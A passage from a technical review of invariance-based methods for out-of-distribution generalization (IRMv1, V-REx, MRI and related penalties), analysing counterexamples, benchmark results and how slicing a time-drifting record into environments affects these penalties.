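Requiring invariance does little to narrow the choice of predictor when the invariant features determine the label completely. Suppose a feature $Z = \pm 1$ always equals the label, while a colour $C = \pm 1$ matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Classifying by the sign of $Z$ or of $Z + 0.5C$ makes no errors in either environment, so requiring an invariant classifier does not favour $Z$. But if the label is 1 and $C$ takes the new value $-3$ at test time, $Z + 0.5C$ is $-0.5$, which has the wrong sign.

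*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds a preference for representations with lower entropy. In the first environment, $Z$ has 1 bit of entropy and $Z + 0.5C$ has 1.47 bits, so this preference favours $Z$. The paper's guarantee for this kind of problem assumes that the invariant features separate the classes cleanly and take no new values at test time. It therefore does not cover the two-bit environments, where labels are noisy, or the overlapping Gaussian classes of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

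In practice the method penalises variance instead of entropy, and with squared loss this does not repair the two-bit example. For weighted sums of shape and colour with no IRMv1 penalty, the average training risk is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - V)$, where $V$ is the average variance of the output. Adding $\gamma V$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\gamma - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)V.$$

If $\gamma$ is below one half, the best choice is the predictor with the highest variance, which is the one that uses colour. If $\gamma$ is above one half, the best choice is the zero predictor. No value of $\gamma$ makes the shape-only predictor the unique best choice.

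### The reciprocal twin

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the form of its constraint. With squared loss, the penalty is zero if $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2]$ in each environment. Both sides can change from one environment to another, so the equation does not force any quantity to stay the same. Their alternative, the "reciprocal twin" of IRM, reverses the conditioning and requires the expected output given the label to be the same everywhere. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

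$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[f(X)Y] \text{ to be equal in all training environments.}$$

This fixes the two-bit example. For the predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the expectation is $aw_1 + b_ew_2$, which is equal in two environments only if $w_2 = 0$. The best remaining predictor uses only shape. The constraint is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex and has no local minimum at the zero predictor. In the other example from Kamath and colleagues, MRI-v1 restricted to weighted sums of the features also chooses the correct one of the two invariant predictors, because $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y]$ varies with $\theta$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ does not.

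MRI makes a stronger assumption than IRM. Huh and Baidya require the distributions of the label and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, violates both requirements. There, $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the causal rule violates the MRI-v1 constraint. The only predictors that satisfy the constraint are multiples of $X_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}X_2$, which are uncorrelated with $Y$, so the best of them is zero. MRI is therefore not a general replacement for IRM, whose constraint the causal rule does satisfy in this model.

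MRI-v1 also still needs many environments. Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[Z_2Y]$ are in general position. Unlike the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this result does not require Gaussian features. But with two environments whose spurious means are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the sum of the spurious features satisfies the MRI-v1 constraint too. The nonlinear construction also remains a problem, because MRI-v1 compares averages over the training data and is just as insensitive to how the predictor behaves outside that data.

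In experiments on coloured digits with $\alpha = 0.1$, MRI-v1 had a test risk of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 under the same optimisation method. Their accuracies were close, at 90% and 91%, because colour mainly affects how confident these predictors are. On two photographic datasets whose environments overlap little, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

### Total variation

Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty as a measure of total variation, which describes how much a function changes over its domain. Here the function is the risk, and it varies with the classifier $w$. Their interpretation assumes that the environment affects the risk through the classifier and not through the features. They replace the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient:

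$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_w\left[|\nabla_w R|^2\right] \quad \longrightarrow \quad \lambda \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[|\nabla_w R|\right]\right)^2.$$

In image processing, penalties on the absolute gradient remove noise while preserving sharp edges. Lai and Wang argue that the new penalty similarly favours a risk that is constant over large regions, which makes the risk less sensitive to the environment. The new penalty is also finite for some risk functions for which the squared version is infinite.

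However, for a finite set of environments, both penalties are zero exactly when the gradient is zero in every environment. If the classifier is still a single number fixed at 1, both are zero for the predictor that uses colour in the two-bit example and for the sum of spurious features in the linear example. In the nonlinear construction, the new penalty is still of order $q^2$. The change may help optimisation, but these counterexamples still hold.

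Lai and Wang prove that their objective can match the worst-case risk if the penalty weight depends on the features:

$$\lambda_\Phi = \frac{\max_w R(w \circ \Phi) - \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|]\right)^2}.$$

Substituting this weight into the objective gives the worst-case risk by construction, but the formula for the weight already contains the worst-case risk over all possible environments, which is unknown. Carrying the result over from training also requires the training environments to include every test environment. The suggested fix is to add combinations of the observed environments to the training set, but this helps only if the test environments are themselves combinations of the observed ones.

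Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose learning the weight. Their method trains the weight's parameters to maximise the penalty and the feature extractor to minimise the whole objective. The gradient term does not depend on the weight's parameters, so whenever that term is positive, the maximisation makes the weight as large as those parameters allow. The resulting weight may differ from the value in the formula above, and it does not change the objective for a predictor with zero penalty.

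They prove that any solution of this problem is a "semi-Nash equilibrium", in which the weight is the best response to the features and the features are the best choice given that response. This result does not bound the solution's risk in new environments. They also prove that their algorithm converges if the update at step $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$. But these lengths have a finite sum, so the parameters would converge whether or not they were near an equilibrium. With $p = 2$, for example, neither set of parameters can move more than about 1.64 from its starting point.

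## Experiments with a few separate environments

The proofs concern which models score best on each objective, but training may not find those models. Experiments on constructed data can check whether it does, because the experimenter decides which feature is spurious and can measure how much a model relies on it. Success shows that a method can remove reliance on the kind of spurious feature that was built in, but not that recorded data contain such a feature, or that someone who did not know which feature was spurious would have chosen the settings that worked.

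### Linear simulations with three environments

Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the three-variable model so that $Y$ has ten causes, $X_1$, and ten effects, $X_2$. They drew 1,000 samples from three training environments, in which part of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, 2 or 5. Three choices give eight versions of the task:

- whether a hidden variable influences $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$;
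- whether the model receives the inputs themselves or a rotated mixture of them;
- whether the noise that differs between environments is in $Y$ or in $X_2$.

IRM's penalty weight was chosen by the method's performance in the third training environment, so no test data was needed. IRM's weights were the most accurate in all eight versions of the experiment, and usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, so it had small errors on the effects but large errors on the causes.

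*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the same simulations for REx. With no hidden variable and unmixed inputs, the mean squared errors of the estimated weights were:

| Noise that varies | Method | Error on causes | Error on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $X_2$ | IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| In $X_2$ | REx | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| In $Y$ | IRM | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| In $Y$ | REx | 0.039 | 19.2 |

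REx fails when the noise in $Y$ varies, as expected from the three-variable example. The size of the error probably comes from how the simulation sets its coefficients. If $Y$ affects a single variable $X_2$ with strength $w$, equal risk requires a weight of $1/w$ on $X_2$. The simulation draws these strengths from a Gaussian distribution, so some are close to zero, which makes the required weight very large.

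Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk reduced the error on the effects from 19.2 to 1.0, but raised the error on the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also raised the two errors to 0.8 and 1.4 in the case that had worked. A hidden variable did much less harm. With noise varying in $X_2$, both of REx's errors were 0.004, about the same as IRM's.

The formulas that Arjovsky and colleagues print for the two noise settings appear to be swapped, which matters to anyone repeating these simulations. The setting they describe as having constant noise in $Y$ lets that noise vary. With mixed inputs, the REx paper reports an error of zero on the effects even where the error on the causes is 7.8, so the errors on the effects do not help to compare the methods.

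### Colored MNIST with two training environments

In Colored MNIST, colour is the better guide to the label in training but misleads at test time. Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and changed only the penalty:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Minimax REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
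| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on greyscale images (shape only) | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on tuning on the test set. The results show that both penalties can remove most of a network's reliance on colour, since the best scores are within about four to six points of the shape-only model. V-REx's 1.8-point lead over IRM does not establish that it is better here, because IRM's standard deviation across runs is 2.5 points.

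The network trained with IRM was not fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still differed at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the difference is hard to estimate there because there are few examples.

The timing of the penalty mattered a great deal. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with a small penalty weight for about 100 passes through the data and then raising it sharply. Raising it earlier pushed the network towards a constant output before it had learnt any useful features. Raising it much later also failed, because the network had begun to memorise the training images, leaving almost no loss for either penalty to act on. With enough training, plain ERM also made both penalties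 very small, although its objective included neither.

One proposed rule is to raise the penalty when accuracy on the training images starts to diverge from accuracy on held-out images from the same environments. This rule needs no test data, but it came from inspecting Colored MNIST runs and would have to work on another task before anyone could rely on it. Zheng and Teng used the same two training environments and got poor test accuracy with IRM, which suggests that the method can easily fail under a different training procedure.

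### Adding covariate shift

Krueger and colleagues then also made the inputs differ between the two training environments, in three ways. The first variant changes how common the two groups of digits are, which also changes how common the labels are. The second changes the mix of digits within each group, and the third uses two versions of each colour and changes their proportions. Colour still predicts the label to a different degree in each environment, so a model must handle both covariate shift and a spurious feature.

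V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants with the original settings. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each level of imbalance to check whether the original ones were unsuitable for IRM. At strong imbalance, no combination got IRM above 50% test accuracy. V-REx exceeded 50% in 4.4% of the trials with unbalanced digit groups, 23.7% with unbalanced digits within each group, and 2.0% with unbalanced versions of the colours.

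This is decent evidence that V-REx tolerates covariate shift better, as the theory suggests. But 2.0% of 340 is about seven combinations, and someone without the test environment would have no obvious way to find them. Where the imbalance was weak or absent, V-REx also more often learnt a degenerate rule close to "the opposite of what the colour suggests", which is more accurate in the test environment than in training. Krueger and colleagues excluded such cases when they counted successes in this more detailed analysis.

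Their experiments on simulated robots were fairer because they chose the settings on a different task from those used to compare the methods. In each task, an agent observed a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of part of that state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test environment. The copy was more informative than the noisy observation, but its scale changed. They chose the penalty weight and its timing on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and then used the same values on two others. V-REx did better than IRM and ERM on both, although the spurious feature was still one they had built in.

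### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a set of programs that trains every method on the same data with the same networks and the same search budget. The first version compared nine methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and picked one by a fixed rule. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

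The standard rule holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on that data. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx under this rule on four of the datasets:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

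VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in four visual styles. None of the differences from ERM is large, and the advantage of nearly 50 points on Colored MNIST has disappeared.

Part of the change comes from what the number measures. DomainBed uses each of the three colour environments as the test environment in turn and averages the results. Suppose colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% and 90% of images, as in the original dataset. If the last environment is the test environment, a model that follows colour scores 10%. If either of the others is, the two training environments have opposite colour patterns that nearly cancel when pooled, so ERM learns shape and can reach 75%. The average is then

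$$\frac{10\% + 75\% + 75\%}{3} \approx 53\%,$$

which is close to what all three methods scored. An average of 52% therefore probably hides two good results and one very bad one.

The rule for picking settings explains why the penalties did not help in the bad environment. On held-out data from the 10% and 20% environments, a model that uses colour still gets 85% accuracy, while one that uses shape gets at most 75%, so the rule selects the colour model. Even if some of the 20 settings made IRM ignore colour, the rule would instead select settings where the penalty had little effect.

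Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other rules. On Colored MNIST, the choice of rule made a much larger difference than the choice between ERM and IRM under the standard rule:

| How DomainBed picks the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back training data | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy in the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

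Leaving out one training environment to choose a model works badly when there are only two. Each trial then trains on a single environment, where IRM has nothing to compare and the variance in V-REx is always zero. It can also favour a model that has learnt nothing. If the two training environments have disagreement rates of 20% and 90%, a model that learns colour in one scores 10% or 20% in the other, while a model that has learnt nothing scores 50%. Picking the latter for two of the three test environments, and a colour model for the third, would give an average of about 37%, near the observed scores.

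The last row shows that the penalty still works when settings are chosen using the test environment, even with only 20 settings and no early stopping. If IRM scored no more than 75% on the two easier environments, it must have scored at least 60% on the reversed one. The same calculation gives at least 25% for ERM. The gap between the original results and DomainBed's therefore seems to come mostly from how settings were selected. IRM can find the shape-based model, but selecting by accuracy on the training environments does not favour it.

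This explanation does not extend to the other six datasets. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM on those six, so its small lead over all seven came entirely from Colored MNIST. One of the six was Terra Incognita, a version of the camera-trap data from Beery and colleagues that helped to motivate invariance methods. IRM scored 47.9% on it and ERM 47.2% under the standard rule, while with settings chosen on the test environment IRM scored 50.9% and ERM 52.7%.

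Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz offer a likely reason. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label each should have. This is covariate shift, under which IRM should improve little on ERM. They also used a larger network than most earlier studies and strong data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes), both of which help ERM. Under any one model-selection rule, no method raised ERM's average by more than about a point. They do not conclude that improvement is impossible, and the datasets may be poor tests of invariance methods if they lack the shift those methods address.

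Krueger and colleagues had instead tuned their settings on VLCS and applied the same values to PACS. With an older network, V-REx scored 71.1% on PACS, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%. Both penalties beat ERM, but by at most half a point, which is far less than the gap on Colored MNIST.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, looked for problems in how researchers had run these experiments. Earlier work on Colored MNIST had usually computed each update from all 50,000 training images at once. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of about 1,000. They also replaced the single test environment with 19, in which the rate of disagreement between colour and label runs from 5% to 95%, and reported both the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments:

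| Method | Average, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average, small batches | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| REx | 67.4% | 3.8 | 68.4% | 1.7 |

For comparison, ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, and a shape-only model averaged 73.4% with a gap of 0.3. ERM's gap is more informative than its average, because a model that follows colour alone averages 50% over these environments by doing well at one end of the range and equally badly at the other.

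Small batches improved the accuracy of all seven invariance methods in the study and narrowed the differences between them. Average accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% with full batches and from 67.7% to 68.8% with small batches. A ranking based on full batches may therefore reflect how well each method copes with full-batch training. Small batches make the penalty estimate noisier, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to this kind of randomness, which can help training escape poor local minima.

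The single test environment had also been misleading. The game-based method of Ahuja and colleagues did better than IRMv1 at 90% disagreement but worse below 40%. A method can do well at 90% by leaning slightly against colour, which is no more invariant than leaning towards it. Testing over the whole range reveals this dependence on colour.

Nearly all the methods lost accuracy when Zhang and colleagues made the layers wider than the 390 units that most studies use. This is a problem for methods meant for deep learning, but it fits the observation that the penalties lose their effect once a network can memorise its training data.

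On less artificial images, the penalties again had little effect:

| Method | Coloured objects | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.1% | 72.4% | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| IRMv1 | 64.4% | 72.5% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| REx | 63.4% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 69.4% |

The first dataset imitates Colored MNIST with pictures of objects. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise a smile, with hair colour as a spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues controlled how strongly smiling and hair colour were correlated in each environment, to test the effect of a spurious correlation in real photographs. Neither penalty improved on ERM by more than 0.1 points. This is stronger evidence against the penalties than the results on PACS and VLCS, which may have had no suitable spurious feature to remove.

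Their own method, BLOC-IRM, trains a classifier for each environment, averages the classifiers, and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk at that average. It had the highest average accuracy on all these datasets, but its lead over ERM was only 1.0 point on CelebA and 0.4 points on both VLCS and PACS.

### Predicting whether a penalty removes or shrinks a feature

The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues explains some of this sensitivity to the penalty weight and its timing. They consider a network that uses a feature $X$ with weight $\beta = w\theta$, where $w$ and $\theta$ are parameters in two successive layers. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment $e$ is

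$$R^e = L_e - c_e\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}q_e\beta^2, \qquad c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^eY^e], \quad q_e = \mathbb{E}[(X^e)^2],$$

where $L_e$ is the risk of a model that ignores the feature. If $L_e$ is the same in every environment, the two penalties, averaged over environments, are

$$\text{IRMv1: } \operatorname{mean}_e\left[\beta^2(q_e\beta - c_e)^2\right], \qquad \text{V-REx: } \operatorname{Var}_e\left(c_e\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}q_e\beta^2\right).$$

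For small $\beta$, both penalties are proportional to $\beta^2 = w^2\theta^2$, which is fourth-order in the parameters, while the benefit of using the feature, $c_e w\theta$, is second-order. Close enough to zero, the benefit is larger than the penalty at any finite penalty weight, so neither method removes the feature completely. A penalty with a second-order term can remove it completely, for example a penalty on differences between environments in the average value of the network's internal features.

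In the simplest version of the model, Wang and colleagues derive the weight that remains after training:

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\, 0\right)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the feature's average covariance with the label, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments. Increasing the strength $\lambda_2$ of a second-order penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite $\lambda_2$. Increasing the strength $\lambda_4$ of a fourth-order penalty only increases the denominator. IRMv1 and V-REx behave like the fourth-order penalty near zero, although their higher-order terms matter further from zero.

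Those further terms are where the two differ. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, $q_e = 1$, and $c_e$ is 0.5 for shape in both environments and 0.6 and 0.8 for colour. For predictors that use only one feature, the formulas give:

| Feature and weight | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| Shape, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, 0.7 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

The best weight on shape is 0.5, and neither method penalises it. Between zero and 0.5, however, IRMv1's penalty becomes nearly as large as its penalty on the best colour predictor. V-REx imposes no penalty there, because at any given weight on shape the risk is the same in every environment. IRMv1's penalty at these intermediate weights may be one reason it tends to get stuck near zero when the penalty is large early in training.

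The advantage of V-REx depends on $L_e$ being equal across environments. If $L_e$ differs, the variance gains the term $-2\operatorname{Cov}_e(L_e, c_e)\beta$, which is second-order in the parameters and can have either sign. In the three-variable model, the environment with more noise has both a higher $L_e$ and a higher $c_e$ for the effect $X_2$. The term is then negative for positive $\beta$, so the V-REx penalty falls when the model starts to use $X_2$. This is the same failure as in the linear simulations.

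Wang and colleagues found the predicted patterns in small networks with one to three hidden layers, but the penalty weights at which they appeared depended on the network. They then tested 13 methods on MNIST digits with a bright patch in one corner as the spurious feature. They trained on four environments and reversed the association between patch and label at test time. They measured performance by the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a model that recognised every digit would score 0.75 because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

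When all four environments contained the same digit images and differed only in the patches, V-REx raised the test score from ERM's 0.215 to 0.735. Its response to the patch fell to 0.6% of ERM's, while its ability to recognise digits barely changed. IRM lost information about the digits at lower penalty weights than the more successful methods. These figures are for selected penalty weights, and Wang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of predicting the useful range in advance.

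When each environment contained different digit images, matched for digit and overall appearance, V-REx's reported score was 0.545, ranging from 0.505 to 0.637 between runs. This result is more relevant than the one with shared images, because real environments almost never contain the same examples. However, each environment also had a quarter as many images as before, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different images from that of smaller samples. Small samples can cause problems on their own. In a simpler model, the penalties began to suppress stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples look like differences between environments.

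## What theory says when environments are slices of time

Applying an invariance penalty to a drifting record requires cutting the record into time slices, and this can go wrong in three ways. The slices may hold too few examples to estimate the penalty. They may be so alike that a spurious feature looks stable. Or the relation assumed to be stable may itself be drifting, and then even perfect estimates would lead to a poor predictor.

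### Noise in small slices

Lin and colleagues analyse V-REx in a simple setting, where a predictor uses either an invariant feature or a spurious one. The $n$ examples are divided equally among $T$ slices. The invariant feature has the same risk in every slice, while the spurious feature's risk varies between slices with variance $\sigma_R^2$. Within each slice, the losses on single examples vary around the slice's risk with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ for the invariant feature and $\sigma_s$ for the spurious one. They draw $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_s$ independently from the same exponential distribution.

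Their Proposition 1 has two parts:

1. If the number of examples per slice, $n/T$, grows without limit, the invariant feature has the lower expected V-REx objective with probability approaching 1.
2. If $T$ is at least a certain constant times $\sqrt{n}$, the spurious feature has the lower expected objective with probability at least 1/4.

These probabilities are over the draw of $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_s$, so they give the chance of facing an unfavourable problem, not of having an unlucky training run.

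The two parts contradict each other. If $T = c\sqrt{n}$, then $n/T = \sqrt{n}/c$ grows without limit, so V-REx should almost always succeed according to part 1 and fail at least a quarter of the time according to part 2. To see which is right, let $k = n/T$ be the number of examples per slice. An average of $k$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/k$ around the true risk, so with many slices the expected variance of the estimated risks is about

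$$\text{invariant: } \frac{\sigma_v^2}{k}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}.$$

The spurious feature therefore has the lower expected penalty only if

$$k < \frac{\sigma_v^2 - \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_R^2}.$$

The penalty is misleading when a slice holds fewer than some fixed number of examples. That number does not depend on $n$, so the number of slices at which this starts to happen grows in proportion to $n$, not $\sqrt{n}$.

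The proof sketch gives the same result as this calculation. The summed squared noise is $T^2\sigma^2/n$, while the true penalty on the spurious feature grows in proportion to $T$, so the two are comparable when $T$ is of order $n$. But the full proof in the appendix uses a standard deviation, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where the sketch uses a variance, $\sigma^2/n$, and this produces the $\sqrt{n}$ threshold. In the 2024 conference version, Lin and colleagues rescaled the V-REx loss but kept that threshold. Their remark that V-REx can fail even with about $\sqrt{n}$ examples in each slice therefore does not follow. In a long enough record, slices of that size would be large enough.

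The conclusion about truly continuous time still holds. With one example per slice, V-REx penalises the variance of the individual losses, so shuffling the timestamps would have no effect. If $\sigma_R$ equals the average standard deviation of the individual losses, the spurious feature has the lower expected penalty in about 26% of problems. This share approaches 50% as $\sigma_R$ shrinks.

As an example, suppose we divide the 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST into either 2 or 1,024 slices, without mixing the two original environments. The finer division adds noise but no new variation. The table uses the two-bit version of the task, with half the squared error as the loss, and compares the best predictor from shape alone, the best from colour alone, and the one that always outputs zero. The penalty weight here multiplies a variance added to the average risk.

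| | 2 slices | 1,024 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Images per slice | 25,000 | about 49 |
| Expected penalty, shape only | 0.000004 | 0.0038 |
| Expected penalty, colour only | 0.0049 | 0.0099 |
| Expected penalty, always zero | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty weights that rank shape first | 24 to 33,000 | 20 to 33 |

In this example, noise makes a constant output look better than either shape or colour, because a predictor that always outputs zero has the same loss on every image and so has no noise. It does not make colour look more invariant than shape. With 2 slices, almost any large penalty weight ranks shape first, but with 1,024 slices only a very narrow range of weights does, and below about 25 images per slice none does. This fits the accuracy of about 50% that Lin and colleagues measured for both V-REx and IRMv1 with 1,024 slices, since a model that had learnt colour would have scored far lower.

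IRMv1 has the same problem if its penalty is computed by squaring the average derivative in each slice. In the three-variable model, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the noise is much larger for the causal rule than for the rule that uses $X_2$. If half the slices have $s = 10$ and half have $s = 20$, this naive penalty is lower for the $X_2$ rule whenever a slice has fewer than about 218 examples.

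Methods that fit a separate model to each slice have a similar limit. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate set of features by how much worse one pooled model fits than separate models for each environment. Separate models always fit at least as well, because they also fit the noise. By standard likelihood theory, this gap for a truly invariant set grows by about half a unit of log-likelihood per coefficient with each additional environment. With 1,000 slices, including one correct feature worsens the score by about 500 units. The feature is worth including only if leaving it out worsens the score by more than that, which again requires enough examples, or enough variation, per slice.

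### How long a slice should be

When the trend is steady, longer slices average away little of the variation that a penalty relies on. If the risk of a spurious predictor rises linearly over the record, $T$ equal slices keep a share $1 - 1/T^2$ of its variance, which is 75% with two slices, 96% with five and 99% with ten. Going from ten slices to a thousand adds about 1% to the signal but multiplies the noise by 100.

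One can turn this into a rough rule. Let $V$ be the variance of the spurious risk over the whole record and let $D = \sigma_v^2 - \sigma_s^2$. The expected penalty on the spurious feature exceeds that on the invariant one by about

$$V\left(1 - \frac{1}{T^2}\right) - \frac{DT}{n}.$$

If $D$ is positive, this difference is largest when $T = (2nV/D)^{1/3}$. Eight times as much data therefore justifies only twice as many slices.

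Capturing a cycle requires shorter slices than capturing a trend. If a feature's reliability follows a yearly sine wave, year-long slices remove the variation completely, while quarterly slices keep 81% of its variance and monthly slices keep 98%. The right slice length therefore depends on a pattern that is usually unknown.

For their benchmark of dated datasets, Yao and colleagues use overlapping windows, which turn $T$ time steps into $T - L + 1$ environments of length $L$. Forty years of data with five-year windows would give 36 environments, instead of 8 without overlap. The extra environments contain no new data, and neighbouring windows share four of their five years. Overlap can also reduce the variation, because years in the middle appear in five windows while the first and last years appear in only one. For a linear trend, the 36 windows keep about 81% of the variance, compared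 with 98% for eight separate slices.

### How much an unbiased estimate would mend

Much of the noise problem is really the bias from squaring noisy averages, which adding more slices of the same size does not reduce. The two-batch estimate of Arjovsky and colleagues removes it. Ahuja and colleagues use a version that pairs up single examples from the same environment and multiplies their derivatives:

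$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e/2} g^e_{2i-1}\, g^e_{2i},$$

where $g^e_i$ is the derivative for example $i$ and $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$. Each product is an independent, unbiased estimate of a squared derivative. Their bound on the estimation error therefore depends on the total number of examples and not on the number per environment. In principle, two examples per slice are enough.

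The same idea works for V-REx if we multiply two losses' deviations from the overall average. For the shape predictor on Colored MNIST, the naive penalty with 1,024 slices is 0.0038 too high. The paired estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0012 for any number of slices up to 25,000. Using every possible pair within slices of 49 images reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0002. The true penalty on colour is 0.0049, so even slices of two images could separate the two features.

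When every example has its own timestamp, no slice contains a pair. If the drift is slow, one could pair neighbours in time, since their distributions are almost the same. But this works only if their random errors are independent. Two successive measurements of processor load, for example, may both be high because of the same burst of traffic. The product would then include that shared error, and the bias would return.

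An unbiased estimate also does not stop a network from overfitting. The estimate is right on average for a predictor chosen before seeing the data, but training uses the data to search for a predictor that makes the estimate small. The sample sizes required in Ahuja and colleagues' theory therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate models.

Their experiments show that the total amount of data matters even with only two training environments. On Colored MNIST, with 5,000 training images, IRM had a test error of 74.9% and ERM 75.2%. With 60,000 images, IRM's error fell to 32.8%, while ERM's was still 72.0%. An unbiased estimate can therefore remove the extra disadvantage of cutting a record into many slices, but the record as a whole must still be long enough.

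### Slices that differ too little

Better estimates do not help if the environments barely differ. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) makes this point for its own invariance penalty: if the environments are identical, any predictor that passes the test in one passes it in all. The paper adds that a larger class of candidate predictors requires more variety between environments. This is a disadvantage for neural networks, which can represent many more predictors than a linear model.

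In gradual shift, neighbouring slices are nearly identical by definition. Take the least-squares predictor for $s = 10$ in the three-variable model, which gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.09 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.91. The derivative in its IRMv1 penalty, in an environment with variance $s$, is

$$\frac{20\,(10 - s)}{121}.$$

| Environment | IRMv1 penalty | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 10$ | 0 | – |
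| $s = 10.1$ | 0.0003 | about 257,000 |
| $s = 20$ | 2.7 | about 55 |

The last column gives the number of examples at which the derivative is as large as its standard error, which is a lenient criterion for detecting it. The penalty grows with the square of the difference in $s$, so a difference 100 times smaller gives a penalty 10,000 times smaller.

Thin slices can still be useful. IRMv1 checks one fixed classifier against every slice, so differences between distant slices count as well as those between neighbours. If $s$ drifts from 10 to 20 over the record, the first and last slices still differ by 10, however finely the record is cut. The problem arises when the whole record covers only a small part of the eventual change.

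A small difference between environments also requires a large penalty weight. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) explains that spurious variables bias a pooled regression, and that an invariance penalty corrects this bias by using its differences between environments. The critical penalty weight depends on both the bias and those differences. In the three-variable model with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the causal rule than for the ERM solution once the weight exceeds about 41. With $s = 10$ and $s = 10.1$, the weight must exceed about 135,000.

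### Why a steady trend adds little variety

Even a record with a large total change may lack variety, because everything may be changing together. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires environments in general position, meaning that for every non-zero $x$ the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X^eX^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e\varepsilon^e\right]$$

span more than $d - r$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation. Suppose that both expectations move linearly in time, as $\Sigma_0 + t\,\Sigma_1$ and $c_0 + t\,c_1$. The vector at time $t$ is then

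$$(\Sigma_0 x - c_0) + t\,(\Sigma_1 x - c_1).$$

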